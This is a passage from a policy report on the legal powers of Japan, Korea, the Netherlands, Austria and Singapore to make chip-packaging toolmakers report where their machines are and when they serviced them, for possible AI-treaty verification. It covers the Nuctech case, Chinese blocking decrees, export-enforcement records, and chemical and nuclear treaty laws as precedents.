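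The president of the EU General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand. His order, *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), rests largely on the subsidiaries' failure to explain why they could not open the mailboxes, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They were free to store their data in China, but they could not use that choice to keep it from the Commission, since any company could then defeat an investigation by moving its data abroad.

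The subsidiaries also argued that complying would break Chinese law. The president replied that EU law determines whether the Commission's decision is valid. He noted that they had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, or that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and failed to get it.

His order was provisional. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice also refused a suspension in March 2025, mainly because the companies had not proved they would suffer serious and irreparable harm. The General Court heard the main case in April 2026 and had not ruled by mid-June. According to VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), an account by Nuctech's lawyers, a central question is whether 21 mailboxes archived in China were "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". Crofts's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’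 of Chinese information in FSR raid* (2026) reports that Nuctech told the judges it had handed over data "under duress".

A toolmaker's home government would ask the parent company for data that its subsidiary holds, whereas the Commission asked subsidiaries for data on their parent's servers. Control should be easier to prove in the toolmaker's case, because a parent can instruct its subsidiary.

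Jurisdiction over service work outside the EU might be harder to justify on the court's reasoning. The Nuctech mailboxes related to work in the EU, and the president relied on case law about conduct that affects the EU market. Recalibrating a bonder in Taiwan has little effect on that market, so Dutch officials would have to rely on Besi being a Dutch company. The EU's subsidies regulation also covers any information accessible to the company under inspection, while the Japanese, Korean and Singaporean trade laws do not seem to be as clear about records held elsewhere in a group.

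Skadden advises companies to consider whether they can separate access to data within the group. If a toolmaker did this, its head office might truthfully say that it could not open the service log. A court could still ask whether the head office had the power to make the subsidiary send the log.

### Chinese law on data and foreign orders

Nuctech relied on China's Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law and Law on Safeguarding State Secrets. The General Court's president observed that disclosing the data would breach the provisions Nuctech cited only if done without prior official approval. People directly responsible for disclosing state secrets can face up to seven years in prison. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* concludes that companies in this position may have to seek exemptions from the Chinese authorities or risk sanctions from both the EU and China.

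The date of a repair at a commercial memory plant is unlikely to be a state secret, but a log from a plant that makes military chips might contain state secrets. The personal-information law matters less, because the sample order leaves out the engineers' names.

China issued two further decrees in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes them as mostly organising and selectively extending tools China had developed since 2020.

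Article 13 of Decree 834, on supply-chain security, forbids anyone to collect supply-chain information in China in breach of Chinese rules. Law firms disagree about how much this changes. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* concludes that it only links to existing law and adds no new prohibition. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* describes it as a ban on unauthorised investigations and information-gathering.

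Under CMS's reading of Article 13, a parent that asks its subsidiary for an existing log faces no new restriction. Under the stricter reading, a toolmaker might run a risk by telling its engineers in China to find out where a customer had moved a bonder. The sample order's demand for present locations could then be riskier than its demand for service dates.

The chip industry may also face tighter rules later. The decree requires officials to list key areas in sectors including integrated circuits, according to Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security*. Faegre Drinker (2026), an American law firm, expects new limits on collecting and exporting data once the State Council, China's cabinet, names the "key sectors".

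Decree 835 lets China's justice ministry declare a foreign state's measure an improper use of jurisdiction beyond its borders. The decree covers foreign enforcement actions as well as laws, as White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains. On 15 May 2026 the ministry used the decree against the EU's demands in the Nuctech case.

Mei (2026) writes in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that the notice forbids any organisation or individual, Chinese or foreign, from carrying out the EU measure or helping with it. A company that complies with the measure risks fines, a ban on business with Chinese companies and claims for damages in Chinese courts. Companies can apply to the ministry for an exemption. In Mei's view, neither EU nor Chinese law excuses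 a company because another state compelled it to act.

Mei considers these penalties largely symbolic for European companies without assets in China. They would have a real effect on Besi, which has sites there and sells to the Chinese packaging companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. The authorities could also ban imports of a company's products, according to Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts*.

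An import ban could cost a toolmaker far more than disobeying its own government. Disco would risk a company fine of 500,000 yen for ignoring a Japanese reporting order. The European Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its yearly turnover for hindering a subsidy inspection, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*. For a company with Besi's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about €5.9 million, which might still be less than the sales it would lose in China.

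The Chinese government might not block an order to a toolmaker. One of its objections to the EU's demands was their breadth, and an order for the service dates of four bonders would be much narrower than a worldwide census. The toolmaker's home state also has an obvious connection with the parent company. But Mei notes that the Chinese side treats the location of data as decisive, and on that view even a narrow order for a log in China could be improper.

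### Other customer states and confidentiality clauses

Other countries where the tools are installed may also restrict disclosure. For instance, if an engineer recorded bonding temperatures or pressures at a Korean memory plant, the visit report could contain technology that needs export approval under Korea's strategic-industries law. Taiwan punishes leaks of certain core technologies, and an official would need to check whether these include packaging know-how.

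Some European states also have blocking statutes. France's restricts disclosure of sensitive economic and technical information to foreign authorities, subject to treaties. Its effect on a toolmaker's records would need checking. An order limited to the date and type of work, excluding machine settings, would avoid much of the risk in all these countries.

Confidentiality clauses in toolmakers' contracts are a separate obstacle. They usually allow disclosure that the law requires, but often only if the supplier warns the customer first and reveals no more than it must. This exception would normally protect Disco if METI validly ordered it to report a service visit. It would be less likely to protect Hanmi if the Korean ministry sent a request that Hanmi could lawfully refuse.

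The contract's wording matters when a subsidiary signed it. The home-state order binds the parent, so the customer could argue that no law required the subsidiary to release the log. Many clauses let a supplier share information within its group, which would help the parent obtain the log. If the clause allows disclosure only for orders made under the law of the customer's country, the subsidiary could face a claim for damages there.

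The duty to warn the customer is a separate problem for a verifier, because the owner of a secret plant could move the machines before the toolmaker answered. The home government would need a legal power to forbid the warning, and even then local law might require the subsidiary to give it.

The table shows how far a valid order to the parent would overcome each obstacle.

| Obstacle | In the home state | In the customer's state |
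|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | The order normally prevails | The usual exception may protect the toolmaker, depending on its wording |
| Law protecting technology or trade secrets | The order may stand, but a court may narrow it | The local law still applies |
| Chinese approval rules for data | EU judges have so far wanted proof that the company sought approval | The subsidiary and its staff risk penalties if they send the data without approval |
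| Chinese notice forbidding compliance | Probably no defence in the EU; unconfirmed in Korea, Japan and Singapore | The notice applies unless the ministry grants an exemption |

### Rules that follow the machine

The United States can extend its export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, a machine may need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant that depends on certain American equipment. The rules apply only to specified products, destinations or users. American officials can therefore attach conditions, including reporting requirements, to some sales between two foreign countries. An official would need to check the current rules to see which packaging tools they cover.

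None of the five states' laws described here seems to have a similar reach. They apply to goods that cross the state's border and to companies and people under its jurisdiction. Austria's law covers its citizens abroad when they give technical assistance, and Korea's covers its nationals abroad when they transfer listed technology. But if a Taiwanese owner sold a used Dutch bonder to a Malaysian plant without help from any of the five states, the bonder's origin would not bring the sale under their export laws.

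Export licences can achieve part of the same result. A government can require the exporter to obtain the buyer's promise not to resell the machine without consent. Korea's draft rules of July 2026 assume that customers ask for such consent. But if the buyer broke its promise, the Korean ministry could pressure only the exporter, for instance by refusing a licence for listed spare parts.

### The third demand when the log stayed abroad

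Suppose the four bonders in the sample case came from Besi and are in Taiwan. Engineers from a Taiwanese subsidiary made the three visits, and their log is on the subsidiary's server in Taiwan. If Dutch officials need the answer to check compliance with export law, they should address the order to Besi in Duiven.

Besi could first check its own files, where spare-parts orders, warranty claims and bills between it and the subsidiary may show when the engineers visited and which machine they repaired. If these were not enough, Besi could ask the subsidiary for the log. Whether Dutch law could force Besi to ask is unconfirmed, but the reasoning in Nuctech would make it hard to refuse merely because the server is abroad. If Besi did refuse, the Dutch authorities could act against it in the Netherlands but could not seize the server.

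If the log is instead on the chip plant's own computers, Besi may have no right to copy it, and the plant has no obligation to the Dutch government. The subsidiary would probably still have the engineers' travel claims and invoices, which could supply the dates and a short description of the work.

If the machines and the log were in China, the subsidiary would first have to check whether it needed official approval to send the information. Besi should keep a record of the application and any refusal, because lacking such proof counted against Nuctech. A Dutch court might then reduce a penalty or give Besi more time, even if the order remained valid. A copy Besi already held in Duiven would be easier to produce under China's data-export rules, but a notice under Decree 835 could still forbid Besi to hand it over.

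The other four governments would face the same obstacles abroad, and their own statutes also limit what they can ask about service visits. Austria's minister would have one more option, because he could question an Austrian engineer who had returned to Austria after working for EV Group's subsidiary.

A verifier might get the log more easily from the country where the bonders are installed, because that government can directly order the subsidiary and the plant to produce it. But if that government were hiding the plant, it would have little reason to give that order, and the parent company's copies might be the only records another government could reach.

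## How the existing powers have been used

Korea and Japan have both used their powers to question exporters about past shipments. Korea's published cases are mainly inquiries into suspected illegal exports, while Japan also inspects companies that are not under suspicion. We found no record of any of the five governments asking a toolmaker where all its machines are.

### Korea's questionnaires under Article 48

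The closest Korean precedent for a reporting order is a set of investigations a Korean official described in 2018. Investigators chose eight controlled items and screened 729 exports by 163 companies from 2013 to 2017. They then targeted 123 exports by 19 companies and sent out questionnaires under Article 48 of the Foreign Trade Act.

The Korean authorities were therefore willing to use Article 48 for shipments several years old, and to question a group of companies in one exercise. A similar exercise for bonders would involve fewer companies, because Korea has a handful of bonder makers, but each would have many more machines to report.

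The investigations are a weaker precedent for unlisted machines, because all eight items were controlled and the questionnaires therefore fit the narrow reading of Article 48. It is unconfirmed whether any of the eight was chipmaking equipment, or how many of the 19 companies had broken the law.

Korea has since automated some of this screening. *Export Licensing Procedure in the Republic of Korea* (2020), a slide deck from the Asian Export Control Seminar, describes a permanent link between the online licensing system and the customs clearance system. The link should help officials notice when a company declares a listed item without a permit. It would do little to help them notice an unlisted bonder, which would not normally need a permit.

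### What Korean customs has found

The Korea Customs Service publishes much more about individual cases than the trade ministry does. It detected trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won ($503 million) from January to May 2026, more than the 655.6 billion won for all of 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Customs agency uncovers $503 mil. worth of trade security violations* (2026).

Goods with false Korean origin labels, which have nothing to do with export licences, accounted for 527.3 billion won of that total, and illicit exports of strategic items for the other 243.0 billion. One false-origin case involved 230,000 pieces of "semiconductor equipment" worth 12 billion won, as 이 (2026) reported in *Trade security violations hit record high*. That is about 52,000 won apiece, so they must have been small parts rather than machines.

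A longer series is available only for strategic items. A member of the National Assembly obtained the customs figures, and *전략물자 불법수출 4년 새 134배…김도읍 의원 “대응역량 강화 시급”* (정, 2026) compared them with the trade ministry's count.

| Year | Customs cases | Value of customs cases (billion won) | Trade ministry cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 6.1 | 34 |
| 2023 | 13 | 30.7 | 69 |
| 2024 | 53 | 191.4 | 68 |
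| 2025 | 34 | 198.3 | 33 |
| 2026, to August | 22 | 819.9 | 47 |

The ministry's total of 251 cases is higher than the customs total of 136 because customs counts only the cases it refers to prosecutors, while the ministry also counts those that end in administrative measures. In 2025, however, the ministry counted one case fewer than customs, so the two bodies may record some cases in different years.

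The value rose 134-fold between 2022 and the first eight months of 2026, but the number of cases less than doubled, so a few very large cases probably explain most of the increase. Customs has also stepped up its investigations. According to Yoon & Yang, it set up trade-security investigation units at the Incheon, Busan and Seoul customs offices in December 2025 and a permanent division in February 2026. The figures are therefore a poor measure of the amount of illegal trade.

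Two of the large cases are relevant to toolmakers. In the first, six companies declared that they were sending complete production equipment for rechargeable batteries to countries where they needed no permit, then diverted it to destinations where they did. The case was reportedly worth 476.8 billion won and the largest trade-security violation that Korean customs has ever detected. In the second, a company exported 816 AI servers worth 250 billion won without licences. The servers alone exceed the January to May total of 243.0 billion won for strategic items, so the case amounts don't fit the category totals and it is safer not to add them together.

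The battery case resembles the diversion a verifier would worry about, where a factory machine goes somewhere other than its declared destination. Customs can evidently uncover such a diversion, but here it was investigating a suspected crime, and the false declarations mattered because the real destinations required a permit. If Hanmi's customer moved an unlisted bonder to another plant years after an honest sale, there might be no offence to investigate.

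세계일보's *2025년 무역안보 침해 범죄 6000억원…1년 새 3배로 급증* mentions chipmaking equipment among the goods that exporters smuggled out through third countries in 2025, but doesn't name the type of machine. Much of the enforcement concerns other products. Customs found 29 illegal exports of cars to Russia, worth 179.6 billion won, over three recent years, according to 헤럴드경제's *관세청, 러시아행 자동차 불법수출 수사 강화*. In another case that 정 describes, someone at a Korean company sent 98 high-precision machine tools to Russia in 76 shipments between August 2022 and December 2023, which suggests that even controlled machines can leave Korea repeatedly before anyone stops them.

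Staffing may be part of the problem. KOSTI has posted only three people to customs to help classify goods, one each at Incheon Airport, Busan and headquarters.

### Sentences in Korean courts

Korean courts frequently impose suspended sentences or fines even for large unauthorised exports, according to the law firm Yulchon. Its summary does not give the number of cases.

Justice ministry data show a similar pattern for a related offence, leaking industrial technology. Of 143 first-instance judgments in 2025, 73 were suspended sentences, 27 prison terms, 26 financial penalties and 13 acquittals, as 권, 박 and 박 report in *산업기술 유출자 60.1%가 무죄·집행유예*. Courts may treat a company that ships a machine without a permit differently.

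Some defendants do go to prison. 세계일보's *대만에 잠수함 기술 유출 혐의 해군 중령 출신 방산업체 대표 감형* describes an appeal in a Foreign Trade Act case by the head of a defence company who had sent drawings for submarine torpedo tubes to Taiwan. The court in Changwon sentenced him to two years in prison, fined the company 5 billion won and ordered it to forfeit about 91 billion won. The judges cut the fine from 15 billion won because they expected the large forfeiture to put the company in serious crisis.

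These penalties are for illegal exports, so they would not apply to a toolmaker that exported lawfully and then ignored a questionnaire. We found no Korean prosecution for ignoring one.

In August 2026 a Korean appeal court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee who had leaked trade secrets while seeking a job with a Chinese competitor. The judges held that whether hybrid bonding counted as "advanced technology" depended on the rules at the time of the leak, according to 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026). By the same reasoning, adding bonding technology to a control list would not make earlier lawful sales an offence, so the ministry could not use a new listing to treat Hanmi as a suspect over machines it had already sold.

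### Japan's routine inspections

Japan's trade ministry (METI) inspects exporters whether or not it suspects them of breaking the law. In December 2025, it reported that it had carried out 86 compliance inspections under Article 68 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act in fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025), some of them by video call.

The inspections began in 2005, when METI made an internal compliance programme a condition for most bulk licences. About 1,190 companies now have such a programme on file with the ministry, including 82 of the 86 inspected companies. Before an inspection, the company submits a profile and a self-assessment checklist under Article 55-8. Inspectors then go through the checklist with the company's staff and look at supporting documents.

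METI passed 19 companies without findings, asked 58 to improve something and made serious findings against nine. A serious finding means a company broke the law, made a false statement or failed to follow its programme at all. If a company doesn't correct the problem, METI may refuse to accept its next checklist.

This is the best evidence from any of the five states that a ministry can demand export information from many companies without suspecting them of wrongdoing. It also supports a broad reading of Articles 55-8 and 68. However, a company that wants a bulk licence has good reason to cooperate and little reason to challenge the ministry in court. METI says the inspections can cover all exporters, but it chose only four companies without a programme on file, which is weak precedent for inspecting a toolmaker that is not seeking anything from the ministry.

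The inspectors also check different things than a verifier would. They check whether the company classifies its products correctly, screens its customers and controls its shipments, and they test these procedures by looking at individual transactions. Nothing in METI's results suggests that they compile a list of where exported machines are.

Some of the findings suggest that toolmakers' records may be incomplete, though. METI describes a company that did not check the end use or end user when it shipped to another company in its own group. Another gave its foreign subsidiaries no training or guidance on export control. If a toolmaker sold machines through a local subsidiary without checking the end user, the parent's export file might show only the subsidiary's address.

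METI considers the programme effective because 77 per cent of companies that had been inspected before had findings, compared with 88 per cent of those inspected for the first time. Only eight companies were inspected for the first time, so one fewer company with findings in that group would have erased the gap.

### What happens after an unlicensed export from Japan

METI asks much more specific questions once it learns that a company has exported something without a required licence. The company may have reported itself, or the ministry may have heard from a whistleblower or another agency. METI's guidance sets out the review that follows:

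1. The exporter fills in a case form that names the goods, the recipient and the end user, and attaches contracts, invoices and customs papers.
2. It confirms that nobody is using the goods for a purpose of concern. METI also asks it, in principle, to ship them back to Japan.
3. METI interviews the company and asks for more documents. If necessary, it issues a formal reporting order or carries out an inspection, and the company then risks criminal penalties for refusing or lying.
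4. The company checks its exports over the past five years for other violations.
5. It changes its procedures, and may have to report on them about six months later.

The result may be a criminal penalty, an export ban of up to three years, a warning that normally names the company, or a written report that is normally not published. METI may also cancel a bulk licence.

The case form comes close to the sample order's second demand. It includes questions about how the end user is using the goods now and where they might go if resold. If Disco had shipped four grinders without a required licence, it would have to find out what had happened to each one.

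METI can also use the review to make a company trace a lost machine, which Article 55-8 alone may not allow. Because METI considers cooperation when it decides on a penalty, a company that calls its customer and finds the machine can expect milder treatment than one that says it doesn't know where the machine is. METI has no such leverage over a company that sold an unlisted grinder lawfully.

METI may also check some goods after they are lawfully exported. Its 2018 slides, *Enforcement System and Recent Violation Cases*, list "post shipment verification" as one of two topics. The term normally means checking that the declared user has the delivered goods. It is unconfirmed how often METI does this, or whether it has ever checked a packaging tool.

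### The Netherlands, Austria and Singapore

We found no published series like METI's inspection results for the other three states. For the Netherlands and Singapore, the closest equivalent is a criminal case.

In July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced a former ASML employee to three years in prison for passing information about chip production to Russia in breach of sanctions. The judgment doesn't show whether officials could make Besi list its lawful sales, because the defendant was an individual who had broken the law. The Nexperia order doesn't show this either, because it concerned the management of a company, not its customers' machines.

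Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers of computer servers about who would use the machines. A verifier would also want to know the true end user. But because the charges were for fraud, they don't show how the customs service uses its power to demand information about unlisted goods. Anyone citing the case would need to check its outcome.

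No comparable case or official count of inspections turned up for Austria. The economy minister may still have used § 63 often without this becoming public, since a letter asking one company about one shipment would normally stay in the ministry's files.

### Has anyone asked for the full installed base?

There is no public sign that any of the five governments has demanded a complete installed-base record from a toolmaker. This is fairly weak evidence that none has, because such an order would probably be confidential and the toolmaker would not want to tell its customers that it had handed over details of their production lines.

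Still, it would be surprising if a government had asked toolmakers where their older machines are. Export-control officials mainly want to know whether a particular sale needs a licence, which they can decide without locating every older machine, and no AI treaty has yet given them another reason to ask.

If no government has made this demand, the reason could be a lack of need or a lack of power. Lack of power is a plausible explanation in Korea, at least for unlisted bonders. It is less plausible in Austria and Singapore, which have broad powers to question exporters and would not lose them by going years without making such a demand.

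Japan and the Netherlands are harder to judge, because a worldwide list might go beyond the purpose of their laws. METI's case is somewhat stronger because it already collects checklists from companies it doesn't suspect. But a checklist about procedures is much less intrusive than a list of customers' machines, so a court could accept the checklist and still reject the list.

A government could test its powers by ordering a toolmaker to report on four machines at one plant, as in the sample case. If the company complied, officials would learn how complete its records are. If it refused, a court could decide whether the government has the power to require the report.

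## Laws that made companies report under earlier treaties

Two earlier treaties made governments collect information from private companies, though no AI treaty yet requires toolmakers to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Additional Protocol gives international nuclear inspectors more information and wider access. All five states have joined both.

The laws that carry out these treaties go further than ordinary export controls. They cover activity inside the country, require companies to report regularly and to admit foreign inspectors, and let the government send company data abroad. The Additional Protocol also requires states to report exports of certain equipment, including where the buyer intends to use it. Neither treaty requires reports of repair visits.

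### What each treaty makes a state declare

Governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. It sorts dangerous chemicals and their ingredients into three lists, called schedules. Each year a member state must tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) which plants handle more than set amounts of these chemicals and how much of them it imported and exported. The state must also declare plants that make large amounts of many ordinary organic chemicals.

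The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out nuclear safeguards, which are checks that a state is not using civilian nuclear material for weapons. *IAEA保障措置及び国内保障措置体制について* (内藤, 2006), a Japanese briefing, explains that under the older agreements inspectors could enter only agreed places and checked what the state had declared. Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed how little such checks revealed about undeclared plants.

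The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted as a model text in 1997, covers some places that hold no nuclear material. A state must declare where companies make certain sensitive equipment, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and update the information every year. Every three months, the state must also report exports of listed equipment, including the type, quantity, date and intended place of use in the receiving country. If the IAEA asks, the receiving country must confirm what the exporting country reported.

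A similar rule for packaging tools would meet the first demand in the sample order. The toolmaker's government would report where the four bonders went, and the treaty body could ask the plant's government to confirm it. But these reports would not show whether the owner later moved one of them within the same country.

Each state had to decide how to get this information from companies. International law usually requires a result and leaves the method to the state, as CISTEC notes in a 2024 article on how Japan carries out treaties.

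### The chemical weapons laws

Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) imposes lighter duties where the risk is lower. The wording here comes from an English translation that includes amendments up to 2022.

- Companies need a licence from METI to make or use "specific chemicals", the most dangerous group. Licensed makers report each year how much they made and the largest stock they held. They also keep a journal of transfers.
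- Companies that make more than a set amount of a "designated chemical" need no licence under the act, but must report what they expect to make at each site and later what they made. Similar rules apply to users of the riskier designated chemicals.
- Anyone who exported or imported a designated chemical reports the previous year's quantity.
- Companies that make large amounts of certain other organic chemicals report each year which quantity band each site falls into.

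The last duty is a useful precedent for unlisted packaging tools. Under it, Japan makes companies report on ordinary industrial products, without licensing them, because a treaty body needs the information.

METI can also demand a report if the OPCW or another member state asks for an explanation under the convention. It may question people who handle toxic chemicals or their ingredients, "and other persons", but only as far as needed to give that explanation. METI would therefore not have to justify these questions under its trade law, whereas it would have to justify asking Disco for a worldwide list of grinders.

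OPCW inspectors may enter a site in Japan with a METI official present. They may examine and photograph documents, question people and take samples. They may also install seals or monitoring devices at a licensed maker's plant.

Failing to report, reporting falsely or refusing an inspection carries a fine of up to 300,000 yen, less than the 500,000 yen under Japan's trade law, and no prison term. The company may be fined as well as the employee responsible. METI may also revoke a licensed maker's licence after a court has fined it under the act, but a toolmaker that needed no licence would not face that risk.

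The act also made some companies report past production. Companies that had made more than the set amount of a riskier designated chemical in any of the three years before the convention's first year had to report what they made in those years. For the other designated chemicals, the period was one year. This is a precedent for asking toolmakers about bonders they have already delivered, but a weak one for a complete census, because chip plants may use bonders for much longer than three years.

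**Singapore.** The *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* puts the Director-General of Customs in charge, as the country's trade laws do. Under the edition in force since 31 December 2021, anyone who makes, uses, keeps or transfers chemicals covered by the convention's declaration rules must give the Director-General written details at set intervals, keep records and file periodic reports. The detailed rules are in the 2007 regulations described in Singapore Customs' *Legislation*, but the reporting intervals are unconfirmed.

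The Director-General may also send a notice to anyone who can give information relevant to one of Singapore's declarations. The information need not concern goods that crossed the border, a requirement that is the main limit on the power over ASMPT in Singapore's import and export law. A person who refuses risks a fine of 6,000 Singapore dollars, six months in prison or both, but only to the extent they could have complied. A similar rule for toolmakers would probably excuse a company that had lost track of a machine.

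International inspectors may enter a site with the consent of the person in control. If that person refuses, the Director-General can ask a magistrate for a warrant, which normally lasts 14 days and allows reasonable force. Obstructing the inspectors carries a fine of up to 15,000 dollars, a year in prison or both, which is a heavier penalty than for failing to file a report.

The Dutch act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention dates from 8 June 1995 and provides for supervision, international inspections and the use of Dutch criminal law, according to the summary of *Wet van 8 juni 1995* (1995) in FAOLEX, a UN database of legislation. *Uitvoeringswet verdrag chemische wapens* (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1995), the amended bill, cites Article 12 of the Dutch constitution, which protects homes against entry, evidently because its drafters expected that inspectors might have to enter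 one.

Much of the detail of the Dutch reporting rules is in a December 1996 decree, the *Uitvoeringsbesluit verdrag chemische wapens* (Staatsblad, 1997). An official would need to check the decree for who reports and how often, and the current act and the laws it relies on for the penalties.

Korea passed its chemical weapons act in 1996, and Austria's Foreign Trade Act has a chapter on chemical weapons. The current reporting intervals, inspection rules and fines under both laws are unconfirmed.

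### The nuclear laws

Japan put its safeguards rules into the law that regulates its nuclear industry, the *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957). One of the act's purposes is to carry out treaties on the use of atomic energy, according to UNEP's summary of the law.

A Japan Atomic Energy Agency chart shows that nuclear plants in Japan account for their material. Under the Additional Protocol, uranium mines, places that make or assemble nuclear equipment, and places that do certain research without nuclear material also report. The Nuclear Regulation Authority handles both sets of reports, and IAEA inspectors can visit the additional places to check their declarations. The exact reporting intervals and penalties for equipment makers are unconfirmed.

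A separate body, the Nuclear Material Control Center, does much of the routine work. In 1977 the government designated it to process safeguards data, and in 1999 to carry out inspections. It has about 170 directors and staff, and its inspections cover about 300 sites in Japan. Far fewer companies would have to report to a register of packaging tools, but checking the register would mean visiting plants in many countries.

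In 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority explained a complete revision of its safeguards regulations. It created a category for companies outside the nuclear industry that import or export nuclear material, so that they would have the same duties as nuclear users. It also changed the procedure for updating information on "managed access", the arrangements that protect sensitive information during an IAEA visit. Chipmakers would probably want similar protection if inspectors came to count their bonders.

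Korea's rules cover equipment as well as material. Its Nuclear Safety and Security Commission counts equipment designed or made for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel among the "internationally controlled materials". The main statute is the Nuclear Safety Act. Korean Law Information Center's *Nuclear Safety Act* (2020) gives an English version as of December 2020. That version is out of date if an amendment has since taken effect, and the cabinet approved one in May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *SMR Development to Accelerate"... What Is in the Amended Nuclear Safety Act?* (2026). An official would need the current Korean text to check the reporting intervals, inspectors' access and penalties.

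Singapore's domestic rules for the Additional Protocol are unconfirmed. The country has no nuclear power plants, so it probably has much less to declare than Japan or Korea.

Austria's *Sicherheitskontrollgesetz 2013* (2013), or Safeguards Act, is the clearest example of a law that lets a government pass on company data. The authority may require a company to describe certain activities by a reasonable deadline that the authority sets, according to JUSLINE's *Art. 2 § 5 SKG 2013 Auskunfts- und Meldepflichten* (2013). Officials must keep the reports confidential and may use them only to enforce this act and criminal law, including tax crime. But they may send the contents to the IAEA and EU bodies.

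The same act gives rights to IAEA inspectors and matching duties to the owner or operator of a site, according to JUSLINE's *Art. 2 § 6 SKG 2013 Überprüfungen durch die IAEO* (2013). The places inspectors may check include nuclear facilities still under construction. A similar right would be valuable in an AI treaty, because inspectors could see a chip plant before its owner had installed all the bonders.

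The Austrian act also applies to companies that make or trade in certain nuclear equipment, or that design or pass on certain technology. JUSLINE's *Art. 2 § 23 SKG 2013 Interne Sicherungsmaßnahmen* (2013) requires them to organise their business to prevent anyone from evading safeguards. This duty may affect an engineer who trains a foreign customer, but it doesn't itself require a report of the visit. The act's penalties and the intervals for regular reports are unconfirmed.

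In notes on the bill, the Austrian Parliament lists three new information duties that would together cost companies only about 3,000 euros a year. One of them, reporting where highly radioactive waste is stored, would affect two companies on average. The estimate covers just the new duties, and a toolmaker with hundreds of machines abroad would have much more to record.

### How Euratom shares the work

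The Netherlands and Austria are covered by a safeguards agreement between the EU states without nuclear weapons, Euratom (the European nuclear energy community) and the IAEA. According to a text on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents, the agreement entered into force on 21 February 1977 and its Additional Protocol on 30 April 2004.

Different bodies collect different kinds of information. Companies that hold nuclear material report it to the European Commission, which acts for Euratom and passes the accounts to the IAEA. The Commission's Regulation 302/2005 has set out these duties and applies directly to companies. The Commission has since planned to update it, so an official would need to check which version is in force.

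The Additional Protocol divides the further declarations between the Commission and the states. The Commission handles those on subjects such as uranium mines, while each state declares the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment unless it has asked the Commission to do so. A Dutch maker of centrifuge parts would therefore normally report to the Dutch government, even though Euratom is also a party to the protocol.

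An AI treaty could divide the work the same way. The EU could join and set common rules, and the Dutch and Austrian governments could collect reports from Besi and EV Group. Those governments already know the companies from export control. However, Euratom had its own treaty and inspectors long before the Additional Protocol, and the EU has no comparable body for chipmaking equipment.

### What these laws added to export control

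Regular reporting is the most obvious addition to what most export laws require. Under those laws, a company reports when it wants a licence or when an official asks a question. Japan's chemical weapons act requires a company to report each year, even if nobody suspects it of anything. Annual reports let officials compare one year's figures with the next, and companies know in advance which records to keep.

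The treaty laws also cover activity that never crosses a border. Japan's act applies to chemicals that a company makes and uses in Japan, and Singapore's applies even to a company that only keeps certain chemicals. A similar law could cover a bonder that Hanwha delivers to SK hynix within Korea, whereas Article 48 of Korea's Foreign Trade Act does not.

Under the treaty laws, foreign inspectors chosen by the international agency could check the reports on site. National officials may accompany them, and Japan requires this. The five states' trade laws instead give inspection powers to their own officials, whom another government may not trust.

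The most important addition for a treaty body is permission to send company data abroad. Singapore's act requires officials to keep company information confidential but lets them disclose it to meet the country's obligations under the convention. Singapore's import and export law has no such rule for a treaty body. In Japan, METI may collect some reports specifically to answer the OPCW, but it has no clear authority to send Disco's export reports abroad.

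The fines, by contrast, were no higher than those under export control. They may have been enough because inspectors could detect false reports and many companies had little reason to hide ordinary production. A toolmaker with a major customer to protect might have more reason to refuse to report.

### How long the legislation took

The table gives the main dates for four of these laws. The first date is when governments concluded the convention for the chemical laws, and when the EU states signed the Additional Protocol for the Austrian law.

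| Law | Treaty | Domestic law passed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, chemical weapons | January 1993 | April 1995 | May 1995 to April 1997, in stages |
| Netherlands, chemical weapons | January 1993 | June 1995 | April 1997 |
| Singapore, chemical weapons | January 1993 | April 2000 | June 2000 |
| Austria, nuclear safeguards | September 1998 | January 2013 | March 2013 |

Japan and the Netherlands each took a little over two years to pass an act. They then waited for the convention to take effect, and the Dutch government used part of that time to write its decree. Japan started the duties on exports and certain organic chemicals on 19 March 1997, about six weeks before the convention took effect, so Japan could collect some of the figures before it had to declare anything.

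Singapore ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, according to 3E's *Singapore to enhance regulatory control of chemical weapons effective 21 August 2023*, but its act came three years later. Parliament took nine weeks to pass the bill, from 21 February to 25 April 2000, so most of the delay came before the government introduced it.

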